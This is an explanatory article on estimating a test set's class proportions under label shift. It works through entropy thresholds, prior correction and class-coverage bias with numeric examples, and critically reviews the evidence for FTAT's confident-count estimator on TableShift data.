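# Estimating a test set's label distribution from a model's confident predictions

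## The problem: class shares change and no labels are available

A classifier is a model that assigns an input, such as a chest X-ray, to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". Its developers fit it to labelled examples, but the class proportions in those examples often differ from those in the data it is later used on. Estimating the new proportions without labelling any of the new data is called quantification, class prior estimation or label shift estimation. One method is to discard the model's low-confidence predictions and count the rest by class.

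Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, give the example of a pneumonia classifier trained in August. One patient in a thousand in the training data has pneumonia, and for several months the model flags about one in a thousand. In January it flags 5%. The model is the same, so the patients must have changed, and the clinic wants to know what share of them have pneumonia, which may not be 5%. If the model catches only half of all true cases, and false alarms accounted for the other half of its flags in August, the real January rate is about 9.9%. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, point out that moving the model to a hospital where the disease is more common raises the same problem.

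Sometimes the class shares are the end goal, as they can be for an epidemiologist, but more often the estimate is used to correct the classifier. In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) write that it matters for readjusting the model's probabilities, choosing the rule that turns probabilities into decisions, and predicting how well the model will perform. They trained networks on 30 medical image tasks and made the test classes progressively more unequal, up to ten to one. The probabilities generally became less reliable as the test shares moved further from those in the development data. On the 24 two-class tasks, readjusting the probabilities with the new class shares cut the error rate by a quarter on average. Godau and colleagues used the true shares, so this is the improvement that a very good estimate could achieve.

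A class's share can fall as well as rise between training and testing. Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues ran a competition to detect early cancerous change in Barrett's oesophagus, a condition monitored by endoscopy (*Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting*, 2026). Such change appears in 158 of the 3,095 public training images (5.1%), but the organisers scored entries at a ratio of one abnormal image to 100 normal ones, to match routine practice. If a detector caught 90% of the abnormal images and cleared 90% of the normal ones, about a third of its alarms would be correct at the training share, but only about 8% at the scoring ratio.

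### Two ways for the data to change

The *source* is the labelled data that the model learned from, and the *target* is the new, unlabelled data. The *label distribution* of a dataset is the share of each class in it. The *source prior* is the label distribution of the source, which in the August clinic is 0.1% pneumonia and 99.9% no pneumonia. We write x for an input, y for its class, p for probabilities in the source and q for probabilities in the target. The unknown is q(y), the label distribution of the target.

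*Label shift* means that the class shares change while the inputs within each class keep the same distribution:

p(x|y) = q(x|y) for every class y, but p(y) ≠ q(y).

Pneumonia is more common in January than in August, but it looks the same on an X-ray in both months. The assumption that only the class shares change suits problems in which the class causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) gives a cleaner example. When a digit reader trained on handwritten decimal numbers is used on binary ones, the digits 2 to 9 no longer appear, but the 0s and 1s look the same as before.

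Label shift changes p(y|x), the probability of a class given an input. Lipton and colleagues give an example in which the only feature is a cough. A cough is weak evidence of pneumonia in an ordinary month but much stronger evidence during an epidemic, even though the same share of pneumonia patients cough. A model that learned p(y|x) in the ordinary month will therefore underestimate the probability of pneumonia in coughing patients during the epidemic.

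*Covariate shift* is a change in the distribution of the inputs. The textbook definition holds p(y|x) fixed, which allows some cases to count as both label shift and covariate shift. González and colleagues remove the overlap by requiring that p(x|y) change too, so that members of a class no longer look as they did. This narrower definition is the one that matters for counting classes. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) traces such changes in medical imaging to new scanners, new acquisition protocols and different patient demographics. If a new scanner produces brighter films, the model may classify some healthy lungs as pneumonia, and the number of pneumonia predictions rises while the number of pneumonia patients stays the same. An outbreak in a hospital that has just replaced its scanner would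 combine label shift and covariate shift.

Even under pure label shift, unlabelled data may not be enough to determine q(y). *Doubly Flexible Estimation under Label Shift* (Lee, Ma and Zhao, 2023) gives an example with three classes and an input that takes only two values. Class shares of 6.25%, 10% and 83.75% produce the input value 0 in 58.3% of examples, and so do shares of 15.5%, 2% and 82.5%. The two sets of shares therefore cannot be distinguished from unlabelled target data, however much is available. To determine q(y), the inputs must carry enough information to separate the classes, and every class in the target must also occur in the source.

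### Prediction entropy

Most classifiers return a probability for each class along with the top choice. *Prediction entropy* measures how spread out those probabilities are. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, use Shannon's formula, where the sum runs over the classes c:

H = −Σ p(c) ln p(c).

With natural logarithms, entropy is measured in nats. For two classes, it is highest at 0.50/0.50, where it equals ln 2 = 0.693. A 0.70/0.30 prediction has entropy −0.70 ln 0.70 − 0.30 ln 0.30 = 0.250 + 0.361 = 0.611. A 0.95/0.05 prediction has entropy of about 0.199, and a completely certain one has zero. Entropy is far from linear in the probabilities, so at 0.70 it is still 88% of its maximum.

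The maximum entropy for K classes is ln K, or 2.303 for ten classes, so a cut-off that is strict for ten classes may exclude nothing for two. Ranking predictions by entropy is the same as ranking them by top probability when there are two classes, but the rankings can differ when there are three. For example, 0.6/0.4/0 and 0.6/0.2/0.2 have the same top probability, but their entropies are 0.673 and 0.950.

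### Correcting predictions for new class shares

Suppose that someone supplies q(y). Bayes' rule then gives the corrected probabilities directly. In the source,

p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x), so p(x|y) = p(y|x) p(x) / p(y).

In the target, q(y|x) = q(x|y) q(y) / q(x). Label shift allows p(x|y) to replace q(x|y), which gives

q(y|x) = p(y|x) · [q(y) / p(y)] · [p(x) / q(x)].

The last factor is the same for every class, so it disappears when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one:

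q(y|x) = p(y|x) [q(y)/p(y)] / Σ p(k|x) [q(k)/p(k)], where the sum runs over all classes k.

*Prior correction* multiplies each class probability by the ratio of its target share to its source share, then rescales the results so they sum to 1. *Shift Happens* (2021) gives this formula. With two classes, odds are easier to work with because the evidence from the input stays fixed and only the prior odds change. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) uses odds to derive the clinical version.

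Suppose a model trained on equal numbers of ill and healthy patients is used where 20% are ill. The prior odds of illness fall from 1 to 0.25, so each patient's predicted odds must be multiplied by 0.25. For a patient with a predicted probability of 0.70, the odds fall from 2.33 to 0.58 and the probability falls to 0.37, which changes the prediction from "ill" to "healthy". For a patient at 0.95, the odds fall from 19 to 4.75 and the probability falls to 0.83, so the prediction is still "ill" but less certain. Every "ill" prediction with an original probability between 0.50 and 0.80 changes to "healthy".

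The formula needs q(y), which is unknown. *AdapTable* (Kim, Kim et al., 2024), which studies tabular data such as credit and hospital records, finds two further weaknesses. The model's original probabilities are often poor, and confident but wrong predictions distort the estimate of q(y) used in the correction.

### Calibration

A model's probabilities are *calibrated* when they match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of predictions made with 80% confidence are right. Zhang and colleagues distinguish a strong form, in which the probability of every class is correct, from a weaker one that concerns only the top class. An accurate model may have neither. Earlier studies found neural networks overconfident, but Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found recent image models underconfident on familiar data. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time, with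 an average gap of 0.094 between confidence and accuracy. An older Vision Transformer was less accurate, at 81.8%, but its gap was only 0.038. Rescaling ConvNeXt's outputs with a single fitted number reduced its gap to 0.016. So an entropy of 0.2 does not mean the same thing in different models. Its meaning also changes within one model when the class shares change, because a classifier cannot in general be calibrated for two samples with different class shares, as González and colleagues note. The patient whose probability fell from 0.95 to 0.83 is an example of this problem.

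### Why counting every prediction goes wrong

The obvious method for estimating class shares, *classify and count*, is to run the model on all the target data and count how often it predicts each class. This method fails even when label shift holds exactly and the sample is very large.

Suppose a single blood marker follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on +1 in ill patients and −1 in healthy ones. A model trained on equal numbers of ill and healthy patients predicts illness whenever the marker is above zero. The model is perfectly calibrated on its source data, and its *recall*, the fraction of a class that it labels correctly, is 84.13% for both classes. If 200 of 1,000 new patients are ill, the model labels about 168 of them as ill, along with about 127 of the 800 healthy patients. It therefore labels about 295 patients, or 29.5%, as ill, when the true share is 20%.

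González and colleagues write the general relation for two classes as

reported share = (true positive rate × true share) + (false positive rate × (1 − true share)).

For this model, mistakes in the two directions cancel only when the true share is 50%. At any other share, the count falls between the true share and 50%. A true share of 5% gives a count of 19.3%, and a true share of 80% gives 70.5%. Each ten-point change in the true share moves the count by less than seven points. More data reduce the random error in the count but not this bias. Averaging the model's probabilities over all patients instead of counting top choices does slightly worse here, giving about 33.5%, because those probabilities still contain the source prior of one half.

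The same lag appears in real models. Kim and colleagues observed on tabular data that the overall mix of predictions leans towards the source's class shares. In *Mitigating Label Shift in Tabular In-Context Learning via Test-Time Posterior Adjustment*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested TabPFN, a newer general-purpose model for tables that takes the labelled examples as context instead of training on them. They found that under label shift it often favours the majority class of those examples.

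### What the practitioner has in hand

If we know the two rates in that equation, we can solve it for the true share. Correction with a *confusion matrix*, a table of how often each true class receives each predicted class, uses this idea. Whether and how we can obtain the rates depends on what was supplied with the model.

In the most restricted case, the user has only the model and unlabelled target data. *Test-time adaptation* in general means changing a model or its outputs during use, with unlabelled target data only. Wang and colleagues call adapting a model in the most restricted case *fully test-time adaptation*. They note that a supplier may withhold the training data for reasons of bandwidth, privacy or profit, and that reprocessing those data may take too much computation. The user can still compute entropies and count predictions, but cannot measure recall, check calibration,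 or apply prior correction without guessing p(y).

Knowing the source prior makes prior correction possible. The prior is a handful of numbers that reveal little about any individual, so a supplier might disclose it even when it cannot share the records themselves. Kim and colleagues assume that the prior is known. *Fully Test-time Adaptation for Tabular Data* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2024) adapts the model using only unlabelled batches, but its correction divides by the source prior, so it also depends on knowing it. In *Prior-free Tabular Test-time Adaptation*, He and Shi report that performance drops substantially when the source prior is missing, and they set out to remove this dependence.

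Someone with labelled source data, or even a modest held-out part of them, can measure recall for each class, compute a confusion matrix, check calibration, and test any estimator on samples with known shares. These results apply to the target only to the extent that label shift holds. A clinic may also have outside information about the target's class shares. Godau and colleagues suggest medical records and epidemiological research as sources, and a rough figure from either can reveal an absurd estimate.

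### Why keep only the confident predictions

A user with little besides the model can still measure how confident each prediction is. The user sets an *entropy threshold* and keeps the target examples whose prediction entropy falls below it. These examples are the *confident subset*, and the label distribution estimated from them alone is the *confident count*. This approach is attractive because confident predictions are more often right, so fewer mistakes enter the count. Wang and colleagues found that predictions with lower entropy had lower error on a benchmark of deliberately corrupted images. Zhang and colleagues base their own estimator on the same pattern. They argue that the most confident predictions of a reasonably accurate and calibrated classifier should contain few or no errors, which makes them a good starting point for estimating the class shares.

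In the blood-marker example, about a third of the patients remain when only predictions with a confidence of at least 0.95 (an entropy of about 0.199 or less) are kept. The model's accuracy is 97.9% on this subset, compared with 84.1% on all patients. When 20% of patients are ill, 92% of the "ill" predictions in the subset are correct, compared with 57% of all "ill" predictions. The other two thirds of the patients, including most of the ill ones, are left out of the estimate. This is harmless here because the example is symmetric, so ill and healthy patients are equally likely to enter the subset. In a real clinic, this probability, called the *class coverage*, can differ between classes. The subset can then give the wrong class shares even if every prediction in it is correct.

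## Making the estimate: average the low-entropy predictions

The confident count takes five steps:

1. Run the model on every target example and record the class probabilities.
2. Compute the entropy of each prediction.
3. Keep the predictions whose entropy is below a chosen threshold, ε.
4. Add up the kept predictions class by class. The *soft* count adds the probabilities themselves. The *hard* count adds one to the top class and nothing to the others.
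5. Normalise by dividing each total by the number of kept predictions, so that the shares sum to one.

Let S be the confident subset, n the number of examples in S, and p(c|x) the probability the model assigns to class c for example x. A hat marks an estimate.

Soft: q̂(c) = (1/n) Σ p(c|x), where the sum runs over the examples x in S.

Hard: q̂(c) = (1/n) × (the number of examples in S whose top class is c).

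### Eight predictions worked by hand

Suppose a model gives eight patients the probabilities below. The threshold is ε = 0.611, the value Zhou and colleagues use, which is the entropy of a 0.70/0.30 prediction.

| Patient | P(ill) | P(healthy) | Entropy | Top class | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.199 | ill | yes |
| B | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.500 | ill | yes |
| C | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.673 | ill | no |
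| D | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.688 | ill | no |
| E | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.647 | healthy | no |
| F | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.562 | healthy | yes |
| G | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.325 | healthy | yes |
| H | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.199 | healthy | yes |

Five patients remain. The hard count is two ill and three healthy, so the estimated share of illness is 2/5 = 40%. The soft count averages the probabilities of illness, which gives (0.95 + 0.80 + 0.25 + 0.10 + 0.05)/5 = 43%. With all eight patients, the hard count would give 50% and the soft count 45.6%.

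We cannot tell from the arithmetic which of the four figures is closest to the truth. Even if all five kept predictions are correct, the true share of ill patients among the eight could be as low as 25% (if C, D and E are all healthy) or as high as 62.5% (if all three are ill). If we report 40%, we assume that the discarded patients have the same mix of classes as the kept ones.

Small subsets can also break the calculation. If no prediction passes the threshold, the last step divides zero by zero, and the user has to loosen ε or fall back on an earlier estimate. A hard count can give a rare class a share of zero. Prior correction would then multiply that class's probability by zero, and the corrected model could never predict it. Adding a small constant to every class total before normalising prevents this. Soft counts rarely need the fix, because most models give every class some probability.

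### Averaging or counting

The soft count is better when the model's probabilities are calibrated on the target data. Suppose we keep 100 patients, each with a 90% predicted probability of being healthy. If the model is calibrated on these patients, about ten are ill. The soft count includes those ten, but the hard count treats all 100 patients as healthy.

Under label shift, however, the source prior still biases the average. In the blood-marker example, with 20% of the new patients ill, very large samples give these estimates of the share of illness:

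| Predictions used | Hard count | Soft count |
|---|---|---|
| All | 29.5% | 33.5% |
| Confidence of at least 0.70 | 25.8% | 29.7% |
| Confidence of at least 0.95 | 21.2% | 22.4% |

Here the hard count is closer to 20% in every row, because the model's probabilities were right when half of all patients were ill, and now only 20% are. For example, the model gives a patient whose marker is −1, the average for healthy people, a 12% probability of illness, but the right figure is now about 3%. The soft count adds the 12%, while the hard count adds nothing. Both columns approach 20% as the cut-off rises, but this depends on the example's symmetry.

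The choice matters less at strict thresholds. With two classes and a minimum confidence of 0.95, replacing a probability with a whole vote changes each kept prediction by at most 0.05, so the two estimates cannot differ by more than five percentage points. At a minimum of 0.70, they could differ by up to 30 points, although the gap is only four in the blood-marker example.

### The version in FTAT

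The most direct statement of the idea comes from Zhou and colleagues, whose method for adapting tabular models is called FTAT. Their equation 3 is a soft count over the current batch of target data, D:

P̃ = Σ 1[H(f̂(x)) < ε] f̂(x) / Σ 1[H(f̂(x)) < ε], where both sums run over the examples x in D.

The bracketed term equals 1 when the entropy is below ε and 0 otherwise, so the numerator adds up the kept probability vectors and the denominator counts them.

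The hat on f marks the model's prediction after prior correction with the class shares estimated from earlier batches, so the earlier estimate affects which examples pass the threshold. If half the source patients are ill and the current estimate is 20%, correction again multiplies the odds of illness by 0.25. A patient with an original probability of 0.40 has an entropy of 0.673, which would fail the 0.611 threshold. Correction lowers the probability to 0.14 and the entropy to 0.410, so the patient enters the subset as a confident "healthy". A patient at 0.75 has an original entropy of 0.562, which would pass, but correction lowers the probability to 0.43 and the patient drops out. An error in the 20% estimate can therefore affect both which examples the next estimate uses and their probabilities.

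Zhou and colleagues introduce the filter to fix a weakness in ODS, an earlier method designed for simultaneous changes in the inputs and the class shares. They argue that ODS fails on tabular data because the tasks are too hard for the model to predict accurately, which makes the estimate of the class shares inaccurate too. They accept that the count of confident predictions is also biased, and they correct it with a matrix computed from the model's own predictions. The bias they describe comes from wrong predictions within the confident subset, not from the subset covering some classes better than others.

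### The dataset behind the evidence

The evidence on estimation comes from one two-class dataset, which Zhou and colleagues call DIABETE. It belongs to TableShift, a benchmark of 15 two-class tasks. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) introduced the benchmark to study how tabular models perform when the data change. DIABETE could be either of two TableShift tasks. One is to predict whether a person has diabetes, with the data split by race. The other is to predict whether a diabetic patient will return to hospital, with the data split by route of admission.

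The appendix to FTAT mixes up the readmission and diagnosis tasks. It describes the readmission task, which has 99,493 records, but gives the diagnosis task's sample size of 1,444,176. Zhou and colleagues probably used the readmission task, since their released code lists it as "diabetes_readmission" and does not list the diagnosis task.

The published scores agree. Without adaptation, the model has an accuracy of 60.8% and an F1 score of 0.512. F1 combines two measures, the share of true cases that the model finds and the share of its positive predictions that are right:

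F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the share of all patients whom the model correctly labels positive, FP the share of false alarms and FN the share of missed cases. The errors, FP + FN, add up to 39.2%, so TP must be about 20.5%. In the diagnosis task only 17.4% of target patients have diabetes, which makes this impossible. In the readmission task it is possible, and the result also reproduces the published balanced accuracy (the average of the recall for the two classes) of 60.6%.

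In the readmission task, the target consists of patients admitted through the emergency room, and the source contains all other admissions. The goal is to estimate the share of readmitted patients in the target, which is 49.4%. Their share in the held-out source data is 41.6%, so the source prior would underestimate the target share by 7.8 percentage points.

### Why counting everyone fails on this task

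We can use the same scores to calculate what classify and count would have reported. If 49.4% of target patients are positive and the model correctly identifies 20.5% of all patients as positive, it misses 28.9%. The remaining errors, 10.3% of patients, are false alarms. The model therefore predicts readmission for 20.5% + 10.3%, or about 31%, of patients, which is 18 points below the true rate and further from it than the source prior.

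The count also changes little when the true share changes. The model labels about 42% of readmitted patients and 20% of the others as positive, so each ten-point rise in the true share raises the count by only about two points, compared with almost seven for the blood-marker model. This supports the argument that a weak model's predictions are a poor basis for estimating class shares.

Results on HELOC, a TableShift task about repaying home-equity loans, are consistent with the argument. Readjusting predictions with ODS or LAME, which also changes the model's outputs but not its parameters, gave an accuracy of 43.1% and a balanced accuracy of 50.0%, with no variation between runs. Since 56.9% of the target examples are positive, a model that labels every example negative would get the same scores. However, ODS and LAME do more than average predictions, so their poor results could have other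 causes.

Neither result shows that confident predictions would do better. A model with 61% accuracy should be highly confident in few of its predictions. If it were calibrated, its average confidence would be about 61%, below the 70% needed to pass the threshold.

### What Zhou and colleagues found

The paper's first observation about tabular data is that changes in the inputs and in the class shares both reduce accuracy, and that existing methods handle the combination badly. The extended version adds a test of estimating the label distribution from confident predictions. It plots the label distribution of the DIABETE examples whose prediction entropy falls below each of several thresholds, compares it with the true distribution, and concludes that low-entropy data alone are enough for an accurate estimate.

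Their description of the plot allows two readings. The "label distribution" of the low-entropy examples could be the mix of labels that the model predicts for them, in which case the plot tests the confident count directly. It could also be their true mix, in which case the plot would show that the two classes enter the subset at similar rates, but not how many of the kept predictions are wrong. The version that Zhou and colleagues published at AAAI 2025 omits both the plot and the claim, but still presents equation 3 as motivated by their observations.

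A second test appears in both versions. Zhou and colleagues compare FTAT with LAME and ODS over about 100 batches of DIABETE, measuring the error of each estimate with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. One common form is

KL = Σ q(c) ln[q(c) / q̂(c)], summed over the classes c,

which is zero when the estimate q̂ matches the true shares q and grows as they diverge. LAME never reaches an accurate estimate. ODS does, but only after several batches, and FTAT gets there much faster. The test covers the whole of FTAT, including the matrix correction and the smoothing over batches, so it cannot isolate the contribution of the entropy filter.

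DIABETE is also an easy dataset on which to look accurate, because its true shares are almost equal. Three estimates that involve no filtering make this clear:

| Estimate | Share readmitted | KL divergence from the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Count of all the unadapted model's predictions | 31% | 0.074 |
| Source prior | 41.6% | 0.012 |
| Equal shares, without looking at the data | 50% | 0.0001 |

On DIABETE, a guess of half and half is off by 0.6 points, so any method that pushes its estimate towards equal shares will do well. FTAT does this because its published formula for the running estimate ends with a softmax, a normalisation that would turn shares of 20% and 80% into 35% and 65%. A low KL divergence on DIABETE could therefore come from the confident predictions, the softmax, or both. A dataset with a true share of 10% or 20% would distinguish between these explanations.

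Adaptation moves the predicted readmission share closer to the true 49.4%. Applying the F1 arithmetic to the adapted models gives a share of about 36% after ODS or LAME and about 45% after FTAT, up from 31% before adaptation. FTAT gets closest, but this too is a movement towards one half.

The change in class shares is also small in DIABETE, the readmission task, which Zhou and colleagues rank below HELOC in label shift. In the benchmark's figures, the positive share rises by 7.8 points in DIABETE, but by 31.4 points in HELOC (from 25.5% to 56.9%) and by 41.2 points in a public health insurance task (from 22.4% to 63.6%) that FTAT's accuracy tests also include. Gardner and colleagues found that models lose more accuracy on tasks where the class shares change more. Their tuned tree-based baseline lost 5.9 points on DIABETE and 22.6 on HELOC. The favourable evidence for the confident count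 therefore comes from a mild case, and a user facing a large change in class shares would need evidence from a task such as HELOC.

Chance variation is another reason to be cautious about how quickly the estimate becomes accurate. FTAT processes 512 patients at a time. If 100 of them pass the threshold, the estimated share has a standard error of about five percentage points from random sampling alone, more than half of the shift to be detected. If an estimate becomes accurate within a few batches, its stability must come partly from smoothing, the pull towards equal shares or luck.

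### Adding a second filter

A method can require more than confidence before counting a prediction. *Online Test-Time Adaptation in Tabular Data with Minimal High-Certainty Samples*, presented at ICML 2026, proposes OT3A, which estimates the target's class shares from *pseudo-labels* (the model's own predictions used in place of true labels) that are both confident and "domain-consistent". OT3A corrects for the estimated shift, then uses the same selected examples to update the model. It outperformed existing methods across a range of shifts, but this is only indirect evidence that the class shares were right, because the results reflect the whole procedure.

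FTAT also checks for consistency, but only when choosing examples for the model update. It compares each example's prediction with the average prediction for nearby examples in the batch, and excludes the example from the update if the two differ too much. Equation 3 filters by entropy alone, so a confident mistake surrounded by correct predictions could be excluded from the update but still count towards the class shares.

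Moving such a check ahead of the count could remove some of these mistakes, but it could also make the counted subset less representative. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients are ill and half of each group passes the entropy threshold, leaving 100 ill and 400 healthy. If every prediction is correct, the estimated share of ill patients is 20%. Now suppose a second filter keeps 90% of the healthy patients but only 60% of the ill ones, whose records are more varied. The subset then contains 60 ill and 360 healthy patients, and the estimate falls to 14.3% even though every prediction is still correct.

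## When the confident count equals the true class shares

An entropy threshold can distort the class shares on its own, as the second filter did in the last example. The size of the distortion depends on class coverage.

### The true shares inside the subset

Let A be the event that a prediction's entropy falls below ε, π_j the true target share of class j, and c_j the coverage of that class:

c_j = P(A | y = j).

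Of N target examples, Nπ_k belong to class k, and about Nπ_k c_k of those enter the subset. The whole subset contains about N Σ π_j c_j examples, where the sum runs over all classes j. The true share of class k in the subset is therefore

P(y = k | A) = π_k c_k / Σ π_j c_j.

If every class has the same coverage, the coverage terms cancel and the confident subset has the same class shares as the target. Otherwise, the subset contains too many examples from classes whose examples pass the threshold more often.

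Suppose 300 of 1,000 patients are ill, and the model's predictions pass the confidence threshold for half of the ill patients and 80% of the healthy ones. The confident subset then contains 150 ill and 560 healthy patients. Even if the model classifies all 710 correctly, the estimated share of illness is 150/710 = 21%, while the true share is 30%. A larger test set would reduce the random error in this estimate but not the bias.

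With two classes, the relation is simpler in odds:

odds of illness in the subset = true odds × (c_ill / c_healthy).

Here that gives 3/7 × 0.5/0.8 = 0.268, which is again a share of 21%. Only the ratio of the two coverages matters, so coverages of 5% and 8% would produce the same 21%. We therefore can't judge how biased the subset is from its size.

Bou Dagher, Bu-Dager and Zegarlinski (2026), in *Label-Efficient Learning for Ground-Based Sky-Image Classification*, measured coverage class by class on photographs of the sky. They trained a network on 40% of a set of 10,000 labelled images, ran it on the other 60%, and kept the predictions with a confidence of at least 0.95, of which 97.7% were correct. They chose the training images so that both parts had the same class shares, so there was no label shift to detect.

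| Sky type | Share of all unlabelled images | Coverage | Share of the confident subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear sky | 21.5% | 93.8% | 30.3% |
| Altocumulus | 7.3% | 88.5% | 9.6% |
| Cumulus | 7.8% | 88.4% | 10.3% |
| Cirrus | 11.5% | 65.0% | 11.3% |
| Cumulonimbus | 30.0% | 63.0% | 28.4% |
| Stratocumulus | 18.5% | 32.7% | 9.1% |
| Mixed | 3.5% | 22.7% | 1.2% |

The last column counts true labels, so wrong predictions do not affect it. Someone who assumed these shares held for the whole sky would conclude that stratocumulus had halved since training and that clear skies had become 40% more common, when neither had changed.

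Training on more labels raised coverage but did not make it more even across classes. Stratocumulus had 0.53 times its true share of the subset with 1% of the images labelled, and 0.49 times with 40% labelled.

### Adding the mistakes

The hard count records the predicted class ŷ, which may differ from the true one. Its value for class k in a very large sample is

counted share of k = Σ π_j P(A, ŷ = k | y = j) / Σ π_j c_j.

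The numerator adds the members of class k that the model confidently recognises to the members of other classes that it confidently mistakes for k. For the soft count, we replace the probability of predicting k with the model's average probability for k among the examples that pass.

The count equals the true class shares when two conditions hold together:

1. Coverage is the same for every class.
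2. The confident subset contains no mistakes, or the mistakes cancel, so that each class loses as many examples to other classes as it gains from them.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, because unequal coverage and mistakes can offset each other by luck.

Equal coverage is more likely than cancellation of errors to persist when the class shares change. Under label shift, the inputs within each class keep their distribution, so a fixed model's coverage of each class stays the same. But whether the errors cancel depends on the shares. If the model confidently mislabels 10% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones, the errors cancel when there are 500 of each. With 200 ill and 800 healthy patients, the "ill" total loses 20 patients and gains 80.

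If 95% of the confident predictions are correct, each class's predicted share is within five percentage points of its true share in the confident subset. But accuracy on the subset doesn't limit how far its class shares can be from those of the full test set.

### A stricter threshold can help or harm

The blood-marker example shows how much the confident count depends on the source prior. The marker averages +1 in ill patients and −1 in healthy ones, and a value of x is e^(2x) times as likely in an ill patient as in a healthy one. A calibrated model multiplies this ratio by the odds of illness in its source data.

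When the source is balanced, the odds of illness are simply e^(2x). A confidence of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1, so the model is confident of illness above 1.472 and confident of health below −1.472. Of the ill patients, 31.8% lie above the upper limit and 0.7% below the lower one, which gives a coverage of 32.5%. By symmetry, healthy patients have the same coverage. If 20% of the target is ill, the count is

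(0.2 × 0.318 + 0.8 × 0.007) / 0.325 = 21.2%.

Now suppose that only 20% of the source patients were ill and that half of the target patients are. The model's odds of illness are now e^(2x)/4. It predicts illness with at least 95% confidence only when the marker value is at least 76 times as likely in ill patients as in healthy ones, because 76/4 = 19. For the same confidence in health, the value has to be only 4.75 times as likely in healthy patients as in ill ones. The upper limit moves to 2.165, more than one standard deviation above the average for ill patients. The lower limit moves to −0.779, and more than half of healthy patients fall below it.

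Very large samples would give these estimates:

| Predictions used | Balanced source, 20% ill in the target | 20% ill in the source, 50% in the target |
|---|---|---|
| All | 29.5% | 33.3% |
| Confidence of at least 0.70 | 25.8% | 29.4% |
| Confidence of at least 0.95 | 21.2% | 16.4% |
| True share | 20% | 50% |

Raising the threshold makes the estimate more accurate in the balanced case and less accurate in the skewed one. At the strictest threshold in the skewed case, the estimate is below the source prior of 20%, which would mean that illness has become rarer, when it has become more common.

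The coverages explain the difference:

| Predictions used (skewed source) | Coverage of the ill | Coverage of the healthy | True share of ill in the subset | Accuracy in the subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% | 50% | 78.8% |
| Confidence of at least 0.70 | 68.6% | 91.5% | 42.8% | 84.4% |
| Confidence of at least 0.95 | 16.0% | 58.8% | 21.3% | 94.9% |

Each increase in the threshold raises the accuracy of the kept predictions but makes the estimated share worse. At a threshold of 0.95, unequal coverage alone lowers the estimated share from 50% to 21.3%, and mistakes lower it further to 16.4%. A practitioner who checked only the accuracy of the kept predictions would therefore be most reassured by the threshold that gives the worst estimate.

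The same model's confident count is wrong even when the class shares have not changed. If 20% of the target is ill, as in the source, the count at 0.95 gives 5.0%. Averaging the probabilities of all the patients would give exactly 20%, because the model is calibrated on data with these class shares. The filter therefore creates an apparent fall of 15 points. Most real training sets are unbalanced, so this case is more typical than the symmetric example, where confident predictions work well.

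### Dividing out the source prior before thresholding

If the skewed source prior makes the rare class seldom confident, we can remove the prior before deciding who is confident. We divide each class probability by that class's source share and rescale:

r(c|x) = [p(c|x) / p(c)] / Σ [p(k|x) / p(k)], where the sum runs over all classes k.

This is prior correction with equal target shares. People who work with unbalanced training data often take the same step, usually on the *logits*, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. *Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023) explains that subtracting the logarithm of each class's training share leaves the part of the score that depends on p(x|y). Label shift does not change that part.

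For the skewed model, the division multiplies the odds of illness by 4 and turns them back into e^(2x). On the model's original scale, a patient now needs a probability of illness of only 0.826 to count as confidently ill, but a probability of health of 0.987 to count as confidently healthy. Both classes again have a coverage of 32.5%. With half of the target ill, the count is exactly 50% at every threshold, partly because the mistakes cancel when the classes are evenly split. With 20% of the target ill, the count is 21.2%, compared with 5.0% before the division.

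The order of the steps matters. If we apply the 0.95 threshold before dividing, the ill patients it excluded stay excluded. Dividing also doesn't change the top class of any patient who passed, so the hard count stays at 16.4%.

FTAT's correction uses the current estimate of the target shares instead of equal shares. This does not equalise coverage, even when the estimate is right. Suppose 20% of the target is ill and the current estimate is also 20%. It is then as hard for an ill patient to reach the confidence threshold as it would be under a 20% source prior. In the blood-marker model, the soft count at FTAT's threshold of 0.611 would be 15.8%, so this step would lower a correct estimate. Whether the final estimate is wrong depends on the matrix correction and smoothing that follow.

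### Classes that are harder to recognise

Dividing out the prior equalises coverage in the blood-marker example because the two classes are mirror images of each other. It cannot equalise coverage when some classes are harder than others to tell apart from their neighbours.

Suppose a marker is used to grade a disease as mild, moderate or severe. Its values are normally distributed within each grade, with a standard deviation of 1 and means of −2, 0 and +2. The source contains equal numbers of each grade, and the model is perfectly calibrated. Its most confident "moderate" prediction comes at a marker value of zero, where it gives 78.7% to moderate and 10.7% to each of the other grades. That prediction has an entropy of 0.666, so if only predictions with entropy below 0.611 are counted, no "moderate" prediction passes. The confident count then reports 0% moderate disease whether the true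 share is a third or nine tenths. The only moderate patients in the confident subset are those the model misclassified as mild or severe. Dividing out the source prior changes nothing, because the prior is equal across grades. If the target also had equal numbers of the three grades, classify and count would estimate the moderate share at 33.2%, close to the true 33.3%.

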